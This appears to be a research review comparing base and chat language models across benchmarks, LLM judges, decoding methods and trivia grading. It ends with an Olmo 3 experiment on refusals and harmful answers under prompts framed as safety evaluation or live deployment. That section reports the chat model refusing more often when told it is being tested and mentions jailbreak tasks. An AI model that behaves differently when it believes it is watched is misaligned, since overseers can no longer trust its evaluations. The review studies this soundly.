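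### Examples that help on one benchmark but not the other

Zhao and colleagues then tried to close the gap for Mistral-7B-v0.2 by adding examples to the URIAL prompt. They tested 100 high-quality examples one at a time, kept the one that gave the best first-turn MT-Bench score, and repeated the search to add a second and a third. Adding two examples raised the MT-Bench score from 6.99 to 7.69, about two thirds of the way to the chat model's 8.06. The AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 8.09% to 8.38%.

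They also tested randomly chosen examples and used the selected examples with two other base models. The next table shows how each addition changed the first-turn MT-Bench score, in points, and the AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points.

| Base model | Examples added to URIAL | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 1 selected | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 2 selected | +0.70 | +0.29 |
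| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 3 selected | +0.69 | +1.13 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 17 random | +0.23 | +0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 37 random | +0.34 | −0.91 |
| Llama-2-7B-80k | 1 selected | +0.37 | −0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B-80k | 2 selected | +0.38 | +0.03 |
| Llama-2-7B-80k | 3 selected | −0.09 | +1.10 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1 selected | +0.08 | +0.97 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 2 selected | −0.49 | −1.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 3 selected | +0.30 | −0.09 |

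The two benchmarks disagree about the direction of the change in five of eleven cases, close to the rate expected from unrelated scores. Much of this disagreement may be noise. With a win rate near 8% and 805 instructions, the standard error of an AlpacaEval score can be as large as one percentage point, and most of the changes are smaller than that.

The MT-Bench gains for Mistral are probably too high as well, because Zhao and colleagues selected the examples using the same 80 questions on which they reported the result. They searched with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and rescored the winning prompts with GPT-4, which protects against the quirks of one judge but not against selecting examples that happen to suit those 80 questions. AlpacaEval wasn't used in the search, so it gives a fairer estimate of how much the added examples help in general.

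The style of the examples may matter more on AlpacaEval. In the later version, three random examples from the SkillMix dataset, used without URIAL's examples, gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 a win rate of 12.5%, compared with 8.09% for URIAL's three examples. The two SkillMix examples that Zhao and colleagues reproduce are both by GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval's reference model and judge. A base model that imitates GPT-4 Turbo's way of answering might well score higher with that judge, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Adding more SkillMix examples helped little, and the win rate was 13.8% with 50.

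Neither version of the paper reports AlpacaEval scores for the chat models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* gives Llama-3.1-8B's chat version a length-controlled win rate of 24.4%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the base model scored 3.0% with no SkillMix examples and 15.5%, its highest score, with 50. If the two studies used comparable settings, the examples closed a little over half of the gap.

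### Decoding and the unprompted base model

Measuring how much a prompt helps also requires a score for the base model without it. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report a first-turn MT-Bench score of 2.93 for Mistral-7B-v0.2 with no examples. In the later version, which uses URIAL's decoding settings, the same model scores about 6.5. The benchmark and judge are the same, yet the difference of more than three and a half points is larger than any average gap in the MT-Bench table.

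URIAL's settings always pick the most probable next token after applying a repetition penalty of 1.15, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. This helps because base models often get stuck repeating themselves. Zhao and colleagues concluded that with suitable settings "the base model alone is already capable of following instructions". It is not entirely clear what changed between the versions, because the appendix of the first version describes the same decoding settings. Either the run that scored 2.93 did not use them, or something else differed, such as the template around the question.

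URIAL looks much less effective against the higher baseline. The prompted model scored 6.99 and the chat model 8.06, so URIAL closes 79% of the gap if the baseline is 2.93, but only 26% if it is 6.61, the unprompted model's score at temperature zero.

It also changes the interpretation of another experiment, in which Zhao and colleagues paired URIAL's example questions with wrong answers. When each wrong answer came from another question of the same kind, the base model scored 6.24. That is slightly below 6.61 but far above 2.93, so a comparison with 2.93 alone would suggest that even wrong answers can teach the model the right format.

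In the later version, Mistral-7B-v0.2 with no examples had a win rate of 2.9% on AlpacaEval, little more than a third of its win rate with URIAL. If the decoding was the same, the prompt makes a large difference on AlpacaEval and a modest one on MT-Bench.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked how much a better decoding method alone could improve a base model. They wanted to sample whole answers from p^α, the model's own probabilities raised to the power α and rescaled to add up to one. With α = 4, answers that were already likely become much more likely. Lowering the temperature is similar but works on one token at a time, so the results can differ.

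In a slightly adapted version of their example, the model can write only "ab", "ba" or "bb", with probabilities 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28, and α = 2. Low-temperature sampling squares the total probability of each first letter, so "a" gets a weight of 0.44² = 0.19 and "b" gets (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.31, which makes "b" more likely. Sampling from p² squares the probability of each whole answer before adding, so "a" gets 0.44² = 0.19 and "b" gets 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.16, which favors "a", the start of the most likely answer.

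Calculating p^α for every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probabilities of the old and new versions. It repeats this many times as the answer grows. Karan and Du estimate that on competition mathematics, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

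The table shows their length-controlled AlpacaEval results for two base models. The last column is for versions they trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Maths-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.05 | 5.29 | 8.59 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.88 | 2.38 |

Karan and Du conclude that power sampling beats reinforcement learning on this benchmark, but the differences are at most one percentage point, about as large as the possible sampling error in a single score. They also chose a different sampling temperature for AlpacaEval because it gave better results there. The maths-trained model is not a chat model, so the table doesn't measure how far better sampling could replace an assistant's post-training.

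The low-temperature column shows more about the effect of decoding. Reducing the temperature lowered Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval score by almost two points, although it raised the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 49.8% to 62.8%. The same change raised the AlpacaEval score of Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which had already been post-trained, from 14.8 to 18.2. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a low temperature always favours the base model, as it did for Mistral-7B-v0.2 on MT-Bench.

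Other recent follow-ups do not settle the comparison with full chat models on these two benchmarks. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) refines power sampling but tests it on mathematics, code and science questions, without a judge model. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) extends the prompting comparison to small models and four languages, using translated versions of just-eval-instruct.

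### A matched opponent

AlpacaEval's usual opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, is far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter base model, so the base models' scores cluster near zero. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an opponent much closer in strength, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the 1,030 instructions and answers in the LIMA dataset. They measured how often other versions of Llama-2-7B beat this model, keeping AlpacaEval's judging framework and length control.

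Hewitt and colleagues' unprompted base model won 2.4% of the time against a lightly fine-tuned copy of itself. Zhao and colleagues found a similar win rate, 1.8%, for a long-context version of Llama-2-7B prompted with URIAL, but that model faced GPT-4 Turbo, so the two figures mean very different things.

Hewitt and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the LIMA answers alone, leaving the instructions blank, so the training did not show which answer belonged to which instruction. This model still won 43.3% of comparisons with the ordinary fine-tuned model, whose lead shrank from about 95 points to 13. The result was almost the same for the open OLMo-7B, whose win rate rose from 4.7% to 43.7%. Training Llama-2-7B on narrow tasks also raised its win rate, to 22.9% with poems and 23.7% with grade-school maths problems, but it won only 2.1% after training on chess games.

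This is good evidence that the base model already connects instructions with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues found further support in a separate test without a judge, which checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the right answer to an instruction than to a good answer to some other instruction. The base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the fine-tuned model 77.4%.

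They also raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4% without any training. They multiplied the base model's token probabilities by those of a small hand-written model with three rules: make ending the answer steadily more likely, penalise repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. Without the ending rule, the win rate was 10.4%. The win rate is length-controlled, so this rule must do more than shorten the answers. Perhaps it stops the model before it adds irrelevant text.

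The rules also show how much the original 2.4% depends on the test conditions. One of the 15 token changes discourages the left angle bracket, because the base model tended to copy the formatting markers around the instruction. The repetition penalty is similar to the one in URIAL's decoding settings. Hewitt and colleagues always took the most probable token and gave the plain base model no such penalty, so that model would probably have won more often under URIAL's settings.

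The LIMA-tuned model is also a much weaker opponent than current chat models. The Olmo 3 report (Ettinger et al.) lists chat models with length-controlled win rates of up to 84.3% against AlpacaEval's standard reference. A 43.3% win rate against a model tuned on about a thousand examples is therefore not evidence that training on answers alone could match modern post-training.

### Models with part of their post-training

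A base model and its chat version are two ends of a range. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, created the models in between by averaging the two sets of weights:

W(λ) = (1 − λ) · W_base + λ · W_chat.

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the chat model. The tests covered 18 matched pairs, varying λ in steps of one eighth, and used two kinds of benchmark. The first was a collection of 21 language datasets, with a few worked examples in each prompt. These datasets have known answers, so they need no judge. The second was AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo.

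On the 21 datasets, every model did best at some λ below 1, usually around one half. The base model beat the full chat model in 9 of the 18 pairs. On AlpacaEval, the full chat model was usually the best, and a slightly weakened version narrowly beat it in only a few cases. For 17 of the pairs, İrsoy and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to test the version that did best on the datasets. Its win rate was always lower than the full chat model's, by 0.9 to 16.6 percentage points.

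On MT-Bench, the chat version of Llama-3-70B led the prompted base model by 2.34 points out of 10, but on the 21 datasets the base model led by 68.5 to 66.6. Changing the judge cannot explain this difference, because the datasets don't use one. They mostly require short, exact answers in a format that the examples demonstrate, and İrsoy and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models too conversational for such tasks. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), which also uses no judge, compares six matched pairs of base and chat models on specialist knowledge and finds that the base models generally do better.

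The two aims conflict less than these comparisons suggest, at least for large models. At λ = 0.625, which removes more than a third of the post-training weight change, Llama-3-70B scored 4.9% higher on the datasets than the full chat model, in relative terms, and lost no more than 1% of its AlpacaEval win rate. At the same setting, Llama-2-70B gained 5.9% on the datasets, and its win rate also fell by no more than 1%.

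## Trivia answers from four matched pairs graded by eleven models

İrsoy and colleagues' 21 datasets needed no judge because their answers were short and in a set format. Trivia questions also have known answers, but a model can word a right answer in many ways, so a grader has to decide whether it matches the known one. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had people, eleven language models and two string-matching rules grade the same answers from base and chat models. Because the answers were the same, if two graders find different gaps between base and chat scores, the difference comes from the grading.

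The 400 questions are a random sample from TriviaQA, a collection of about 95,000 questions from quiz websites, each with a list of acceptable short answers. Four base models and their chat versions answered them: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. Thakur and colleagues list version 0.1 of the Mistral base model but version 0.2 of the chat model, so that pair is not an exact match. GPT-4 Turbo also answered the questions, with no base version for comparison. All the models, including the judges, date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

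Each prompt contained five example questions with brief answers such as "Tokyo, Japan". The base models continued the list, while the chat models also got an instruction to answer in a few words. Each judge then received the question, the acceptable answers and the model's answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". This single-answer grading should be easier than grading on MT-Bench, because the judge doesn't need to come up with the correct answer itself.

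Three people first graded 1,200 answers and agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. Because agreement was so high, Thakur and colleagues had one person grade each answer in the main comparison.

### The base model's lead under each grader

The table gives the base model's lead in percentage points, which is the base–chat gap with its sign reversed. One question is worth 0.25 points. Scott's π, explained below, measures how well a grader agrees with people.

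| Grader | Scott's π | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.96 | 6.50 | 16.25 | 11.50 | 11.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.88 | 7.25 | 11.50 | 10.75 | 11.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 6.50 | 9.50 | 11.00 | 11.75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 6.00 | 12.50 | 9.50 | 13.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 8.00 | 14.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 5.00 | 12.75 | 9.00 | 7.00 |
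| Llama-2-70B | 0.69 | 3.75 | 5.75 | 9.00 | 7.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 3.50 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 8.25 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.65 | 5.75 | 29.75 | 3.50 | 6.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 14.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.26 | 21.25 | 46.00 | 22.75 | 28.25 |
| Contains | 0.64 | 11.75 | 13.75 | 8.50 | 13.25 |
| Exact match | – | 22.75 | 55.75 | 27.50 | 39.25 |

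The base model leads in 43 of the 44 combinations of model judge and pair, and ties in the other. It also leads in all four pairs under human grading and both string-matching rules. The 44 results are not independent, because they all come from the same four pairs of answer sets, but even a poor choice among these judges would not have put the chat model ahead.

The leads in the human grades are also too large to be chance. Thakur and colleagues report that only the base model was right on almost 14% of questions and only the chat model on 2.5%, which fit Llama-2-70B. That is about 55 questions against 10, and the test applied earlier to Lin and colleagues' human comparison gives a z of −5.6. The smallest lead, 26 questions for Llama-2-7B, would pass the same test unless the two models' grades differed on more than 176 of the 400 questions.

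The size of the lead varies much more from grader to grader. For Llama-2-13B, it is 16.25 points when people grade the answers, 46 with Gemma-2B as the judge, and 55.75 with exact match. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, it is 0.5 points, or two questions, which a researcher would reasonably report as no difference.

A second set of scores in the same paper differs in three places, all for base models. The human graders' score for Llama-2-7B is 62.25 instead of 62.50. Llama-2-13B gets 76.50 instead of 75.50 from Llama-3-70B, and 75.00 instead of 71.50 from GPT-4 Turbo. Only the GPT-4 Turbo difference matters much, because it would raise the base model's lead over its chat version from 12.5 points to 16, almost exactly the lead under human grading.

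### Why exact match widens the gap

Exact match accepts a response only if the entire response is the same as one of the acceptable answers, ignoring capitalization. A chat model that gives the right answer in a full sentence therefore fails. Llama-2-13B's chat version seems to have replied in full sentences almost every time, despite the instruction to be brief. Exact match accepted one of its 400 answers, while human graders accepted 226.

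Compared with human grading, exact match lowers the four base models' scores by 12 to 20 points and the four chat models' scores by 32 to 56. Base models lose less because they copy the bare style of the five examples more closely. Under exact match, the base models Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B even score higher than GPT-4 Turbo, whose answers human graders marked correct 91.5% of the time.

More lenient string-matching measures have the same weakness. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the answer "Sweden" gets a word-overlap score of 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" gets 0.40. Changing only the answering instructions moved one model's average score on a memory benchmark by 34 points.

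The "contains" rule accepts a response if an acceptable answer appears anywhere in it. This removes most of the penalty for extra words, but the rule still rejects correct answers that are worded differently. It lowers the base models' scores by 12 to 16 points and the chat models' by 10 to 17, so its errors mostly cancel when the two are compared. The average gap between them across the four pairs is 11.8 points under this rule and 11.3 under human grading, which is closer than most of the model judges get.

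The Mistral base model scores 59.5% under the "exact match" rule and 57.25% under the "contains" rule, although any response that passes "exact match" should also pass "contains". Either one of these string-matching scores is wrong or the rules did not work as described.

### How lenient judges shrink the gap

Most of the model judges make the opposite error and pass wrong answers. This helps the weaker model more, because it has more wrong answers to pass. Human graders marked 109 of the Llama-2-13B base model's answers wrong and 174 of the chat model's. If a judge passed half of each model's wrong answers and made no other errors, the base model's lead would halve, from 65 questions to about 32.

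For this pair, Llama-3-8B passed 42 more base answers and 105 more chat answers than people did, so it must have accepted at least 39% of the wrong base answers and at least 60% of the wrong chat answers. If it had accepted 39% of both, the base model's lead would still have been about 10 points. Most of the remaining loss in the lead comes from accepting wrong chat answers at a higher rate than wrong base answers, and such a difference can in principle reverse a lead.

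Thakur and colleagues describe leniency with a simple model. A judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c, and otherwise guesses, calling the answer correct with probability P₊. If s is the true share of correct answers, the judge's score should be

S = P_c · s + (1 − P_c) · P₊.

They estimate P₊ at between 0.69 and 0.99 for every judge except JudgeLM, so these judges usually mark an answer correct when they guess. But P₊ is the same for both models being compared and drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. The statistical model therefore predicts a lead of P_c times the lead under human grading, whether the judge's guesses are lenient or harsh.

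For the five judges with the highest π, the prediction is within 0.7 points of the average lead they gave. It is far off for the weakest judge, Gemma-2B, whose P_c of 0.38 implies an average lead of 4.3 points, while the lead it gave was 29.6. Gemma-2B overrated all four base models and underrated three of the four chat models. Gemma-2B, JudgeLM and exact match all give Llama-2-13B by far their largest lead, so the two judges may have had trouble with the wording of that chat model's answers too, though this is a guess.

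The best judges are lenient mainly towards incomplete answers. Thakur and colleagues manually analysed the Llama-2-7B base model's errors and found that GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of answers naming the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that gave just part of the required information. Llama-3-70B, also acting as a judge, caught 96.6% and 23.3%. The instructions may be part of the reason, because human graders had a written rule to reject incomplete answers, but the main judging prompt printed in the paper doesn't include it.

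Weaker judges also made stranger mistakes. Llama-2-70B accepted a significant number of answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure", and many judges sometimes rejected an answer that matched one on the list of acceptable answers word for word.

### Percent agreement and Scott's π

Percent agreement, the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict, can hide these problems. When most answers are correct, a judge can agree with people most of the time by passing everything. Scott's π corrects for this:

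π = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With both graders' verdicts pooled, p_e is the squared share of "correct" verdicts plus the squared share of "incorrect" verdicts. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

People passed 83.75% of the Llama-2-70B base model's answers, so a judge that passed all of them would have 83.75% agreement with people. The pooled share of "correct" verdicts would be about 91.9%, which gives a p_e of 0.851 and a π of −0.09. Llama-3-8B was slightly less lenient as a judge, passing 91.5% of the same answers. Its average percent agreement over all nine models is well above 80%, but its π is only 0.59.

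An earlier version of the paper used Cohen's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from each grader's own share of "correct" verdicts. The researchers dropped it because it treats differences in strictness between graders as part of the chance baseline, and those differences were one of the things they wanted to detect. One appendix still prints Cohen's formula under Scott's name, so it is not certain which formula produced the numbers. The two formulas give nearly equal results when agreement is high.

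A high π doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. Thakur and colleagues write that their best judges' scores differ from the human scores by up to 5 points, but their results include larger differences. For the chat version of Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-70B's score is 7.5 points too high and Llama-3.1-70B's is 8.25 points too high. These errors account for most of the difference between the lead in each judge's scores and the lead in the human scores for that pair.

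### Good rankings from inaccurate scores

A judge can inflate every score and still put the models in roughly the right order. Mistral-7B gives scores that are 5 to 18 points too high, but Thakur and colleagues report that its ranking has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and above Llama-3-70B's 0.93. The contains rule reaches 0.99. They conclude that cheap graders may be good enough when the aim is only to rank models.

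Those figures are averages over five random selections of six models. The correlation calculated from the published scores for all nine models is 0.93 for Mistral-7B, 0.97 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B, and 0.98 for the contains method. Mistral-7B's main error is ranking Llama-2-13B's chat version sixth instead of eighth, above the Llama-2-7B base model, because it inflates that chat model's score the most.

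None of these differences is large. People scored the third, fourth and fifth models within one point of each other, so a few questions could change the human ranking too. The nine models were also fairly easy to rank, because their scores ranged from 56% to 91.5%. A grading method can therefore rank them all correctly and still be far off on the gap within one pair. For example, the contains rule ranks both versions of Llama-2-7B where people did, but nearly doubles the gap between them, from 6.5 to 11.75 points.

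### Four judging prompts

Thakur and colleagues also tested the judges with four different prompts. Two short ones, of about 45 and 58 tokens, ask only for a verdict. A prompt of 245 tokens adds rules for deciding when an answer matches, and one of 301 tokens adds examples. As the instructions grew, the three best judges agreed with people only slightly better, and the other judges tended to do worse.

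They suggest that weaker judges cannot follow so many instructions at once. But the longer prompts are also somewhat contradictory. In the 245-token version, the judge must evaluate answers as "True" or "False" but output only "correct" or "incorrect". In the 301-token version, it must output one of those last two words, but a later instruction allows "maybe correct". The test therefore cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of confusing instructions.

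It also measures agreement with people, not the base–chat gap under each prompt, so two prompts could give the same π and still produce different gaps. For example, the longest prompt tells judges to accept correct answers that are unnecessarily wordy, which should mostly help chat models.

A newer experiment suggests why agreement alone is not enough to evaluate a judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten more recent judges on 600 very difficult questions, giving them the right answers and prompts of three lengths. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly changed with the prompt, but wrong answers marked correct fell from 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest.

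If the error rate stayed at 3.5%, the judges' scores would be about 2.2 points too high with the short prompt and 0.2 points too high with the long one. These errors are small compared with the 11-point average lead on TriviaQA, but they could matter for two closely matched models. The judges' true accuracy may be lower, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of their judge configurations agreed on it. All the answers came from one model, so the experiment has no base–chat gap to measure.

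### Did the chat models lose knowledge?

The human graders ignored extra words in the answers, so those words cannot explain why the base models scored higher under human grading. Thakur and colleagues considered instead that the chat models might have performed worse with a prompt format that suits base models, or that chat training might have made them "unlearn" some knowledge.

To decide between the two explanations, Thakur and colleagues sorted the errors of Llama-2-70B and its chat version by type. Most types were about equally common in both, but the chat model incorrectly named a plausible person or thing much more often. Asked which British artist's works include *The First Real Target*, the base model correctly named Peter Blake and the chat model named Patrick Caulfield. The chat model was no more likely to give answers that made no sense or didn't address the question, so the researchers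 found no support for the format explanation. They concluded that the difference was at least partly due to unlearning.

This distribution of errors may also explain why the best judges come within 2 points of the lead measured by human graders for Llama-2-70B, since the chat model's additional mistakes are mostly of a kind that these judges nearly always mark wrong.

It is weaker as an argument against the format explanation, because an unfamiliar prompt could make a model recall the wrong name without making its answer unreadable. A better test is to give both models the same prompt. Khalil and Mourad (2026) did this in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, using 100 questions about the areas of places. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure, so they needed no judge. The Gemma-3-27B base model got 88% right. Its chat version got 59% with chat prompts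 and 58% with the same kind of unfinished sentence that the base model completed, so the format made almost no difference to its score.

The loss varies a good deal between models. On the same questions, the chat versions of Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Nemo were only 8 points behind their base models with chat prompts. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) tracked individual multiple-choice questions and also found low to moderate losses from instruction tuning, with the largest in culture and general knowledge. Many answers to mathematics questions changed from wrong to right.

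It is harder to show that the chat models no longer have the knowledge. Khalil and Mourad infer that Gemma-3-27B's chat version forgot facts, partly because it gave the right answer at least once in 8 to 12 attempts for only 69% of questions, compared with 95% for the base model. But 12 attempts may be too few to find everything a model knows. In *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised three chat models' accuracy on TriviaQA by 6 to 11 points, with no overlap between the training and test facts. After training, each model correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions it had previously failed in all 128 attempts, so it presumably had some of those facts already.

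Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can produce a similar apparent loss. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on medical questions, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%. Its ability to pick the right answer from several options hardly changed. In a sample of 300 questions that only the original model got right, 77% of the tuned model's failures came from wordiness or format, and a prompt with four examples recovered 90% of the answers.

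That remedy would not remove the gap Thakur and colleagues found, because their chat models already had five examples and a human grader who ignored extra words. The chat models did recall fewer answers than the base models under a reasonable prompt. "Unlearning" is too strong a name for this, because nobody tested whether the Llama-2 chat models could still recognise the answers they missed or produce them after more attempts. The result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, but it suggests that post-training can change more than the format of an answer.

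### What the trivia task leaves out

This test suits base models well because five examples show them exactly what to write, and they can stop after a few words. The questions don't test the skills that post-training mostly aims to improve, such as following unusual instructions, answering a follow-up, organising a long explanation or deciding whether to refuse. So the base models' lead here doesn't conflict with the chat models' lead on MT-Bench.

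The judges were also given the right answers, which MT-Bench and AlpacaEval judges usually lack. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps on difficult mathematics problems. With the right answer in its prompt, the large model DeepSeek-V3 reached a π of 0.98 against an automatic checker. Without it, π fell to 0.72. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it had the answer. Current judges would therefore probably reproduce the human leads on TriviaQA more closely than those of 2024 did, but they could still make large errors on questions without an answer key.

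## Refusals and harmful answers in OLMo 3 before and after post-training

Harmful requests have no answer key, so a judge has to apply some definition of a harmful answer. Two judges with different definitions can disagree without either making a mistake. In May 2026, two researchers published an experiment that shows this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and its chat version. Their two judges labelled the same answers, as in the trivia experiment.

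### Twenty tasks in three frames

The researchers wanted to know whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. They used 20 tasks of four kinds: harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules), ambiguous requests and harmless ones. One ambiguous task is to identify which household chemicals release toxic gas when mixed, and one harmless task is to summarize *Pride and Prejudice*.

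Each of the 20 tasks had two wordings and three frames. The evaluation frame described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, the deployment frame described a live user interaction, and the neutral frame did neither. Each model answered every combination seven times, producing 20 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 840 answers, or 280 per frame.

The main judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, put every answer into one of four categories. Refusals include explicit refusals, apologies and empty answers. Harmful compliance means providing the harmful information or instructions requested. Meta-completion means continuing the prompt as if it were a template, for instance by adding formatting rules. Off-topic answers are irrelevant or nonsensical.

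The researchers removed the frame from the prompt before Qwen graded the answer, so Qwen saw only the task and the answer. This prevents a prompt's mention of a safety evaluation from making Qwen grade more strictly, although an answer could still reveal its frame by referring to it.

### Results from the first judge

The table gives the percentage of answers in each category.

| Category | Base, evaluation | Base, deployment | Base, neutral | Chat, evaluation | Chat, deployment | Chat, neutral |
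|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 25.7 | 36.4 | 25.7 | 59.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| Harmful compliance | 26.1 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Meta-completion | 30.0 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| Off-topic | 18.2 | 18.2 | 17.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Post-training raised refusals by 33.6 percentage points in the evaluation frame, 18.6 in the deployment frame and 21.8 in the neutral frame. It lowered harmful compliance in those frames by 22.5, 13.3 and 13.2 points, respectively.

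These changes are large, but they come from only 20 tasks, and a model's answers to the same task tend to be alike. The researchers used a regression to account for this. In the neutral frame, a rise in refusals this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000 (p = 0.003). The fall in harmful compliance would occur by chance about 8 times in 100 (p = 0.084), so the experiment doesn't rule out that post-training had no effect on harmful compliance in that frame.

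The refusal figures also include empty answers, which made up about 51% of the chat model's answers to the more harmful tasks. If those tasks were half of the 20, about 214 answers were empty, compared with 453 refusals in total. An empty answer does no harm, but it could come from a formatting problem rather than training to refuse, and the researchers could not rule out an effect of the chat template.

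None of the four categories (refusal, harmful answer, continued template and off-topic) fits a good answer to a harmless request, such as a correct summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, but Qwen had to assign one of them. This may be why the chat model has more meta-completions than the base model (39% against 31% overall), although one would expect post-training to make them rarer. The first two rows of the table are therefore more informative than the last two.

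The base model had probably already trained on some refusals. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data to base training, and some of it came from Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project whose data included safety examples, according to *Tulu 3* (2024). The base model's 29% refusal rate across the three frames is therefore not evidence that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to refuse.

### Which frame makes each model more cautious

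The base model refused most often in the deployment frame, and the chat model refused most often in the evaluation frame. The researchers concluded that post-training had reversed the pattern.

The chat model's half of this reversal is less certain than the base model's. The chat model refused 4.3 points more often in the evaluation frame than in the deployment frame, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.141). It refused 11.8 points more often in the evaluation frame than in the neutral frame, a difference that is better supported (p = 0.007). It also gave harmful answers 3.6 points less often in the evaluation frame than in the deployment frame (p = 0.024), and no task showed the opposite pattern.

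A reversal also requires the frame's effect to differ between the two models. The evaluation frame's effect, measured against the neutral frame, did differ (p = 0.050 for refusals and 0.025 for harmful compliance). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 20 tasks, the p-values rose to 0.062 and 0.18. The harm result kept the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, so its direction seems more certain than its size.

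The evaluation frame also mentions safety, so even a reliable result would not show that the chat model responds to being tested as such. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separated the two ideas by starting a model's written reasoning with a remark about either capability testing or safety testing. In most comparisons, Qwen3-32B refused less often after the capability remark, and a larger Olmo 3 reasoning model showed a similar trend. The word "safety" may therefore explain some of the extra refusals.

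### Helping with a request and containing unsafe text

The researchers then relabelled all the answers with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier. According to Meta's model card, it marks a text as safe or unsafe and lists the hazard categories that an unsafe text violates. Its label depends on whether the answer contains dangerous material, whatever the user wanted, whereas Qwen's label for harmful compliance depends on whether the model gave the user the harmful thing requested.

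Some of the disagreements follow from this. Llama Guard flagged refusals that named the dangerous subject, such as a sentence declining to help make a firearm untraceable. Qwen correctly labelled these as refusals. In other cases, Qwen labelled general explanations of lock-picking as harmful compliance, while Llama Guard passed them because they were not direct instructions.

Agreement between the two judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.24 to +0.42 across six models. It was highest for the Olmo 3 chat model and lowest for Llama-3.1-70B, where the judges agreed less often than they would by chance. For the Olmo 3 base model, kappa was 0.04.

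The chat model's kappa allows a rough reconstruction. Qwen labelled 48 of its 840 answers as harmful and Llama Guard flagged 124. Chance agreement is then

0.057 × 0.148 + 0.943 × 0.852 = 0.812,

and a kappa of 0.417 implies that the judges agreed on about 89% of answers. If the researchers calculated kappa from these two labels over all 840 answers, both judges flagged about 40 answers, Qwen alone flagged 8 and Llama Guard alone flagged 84. Llama Guard thus caught most of what Qwen called harmful, along with twice as many other answers.

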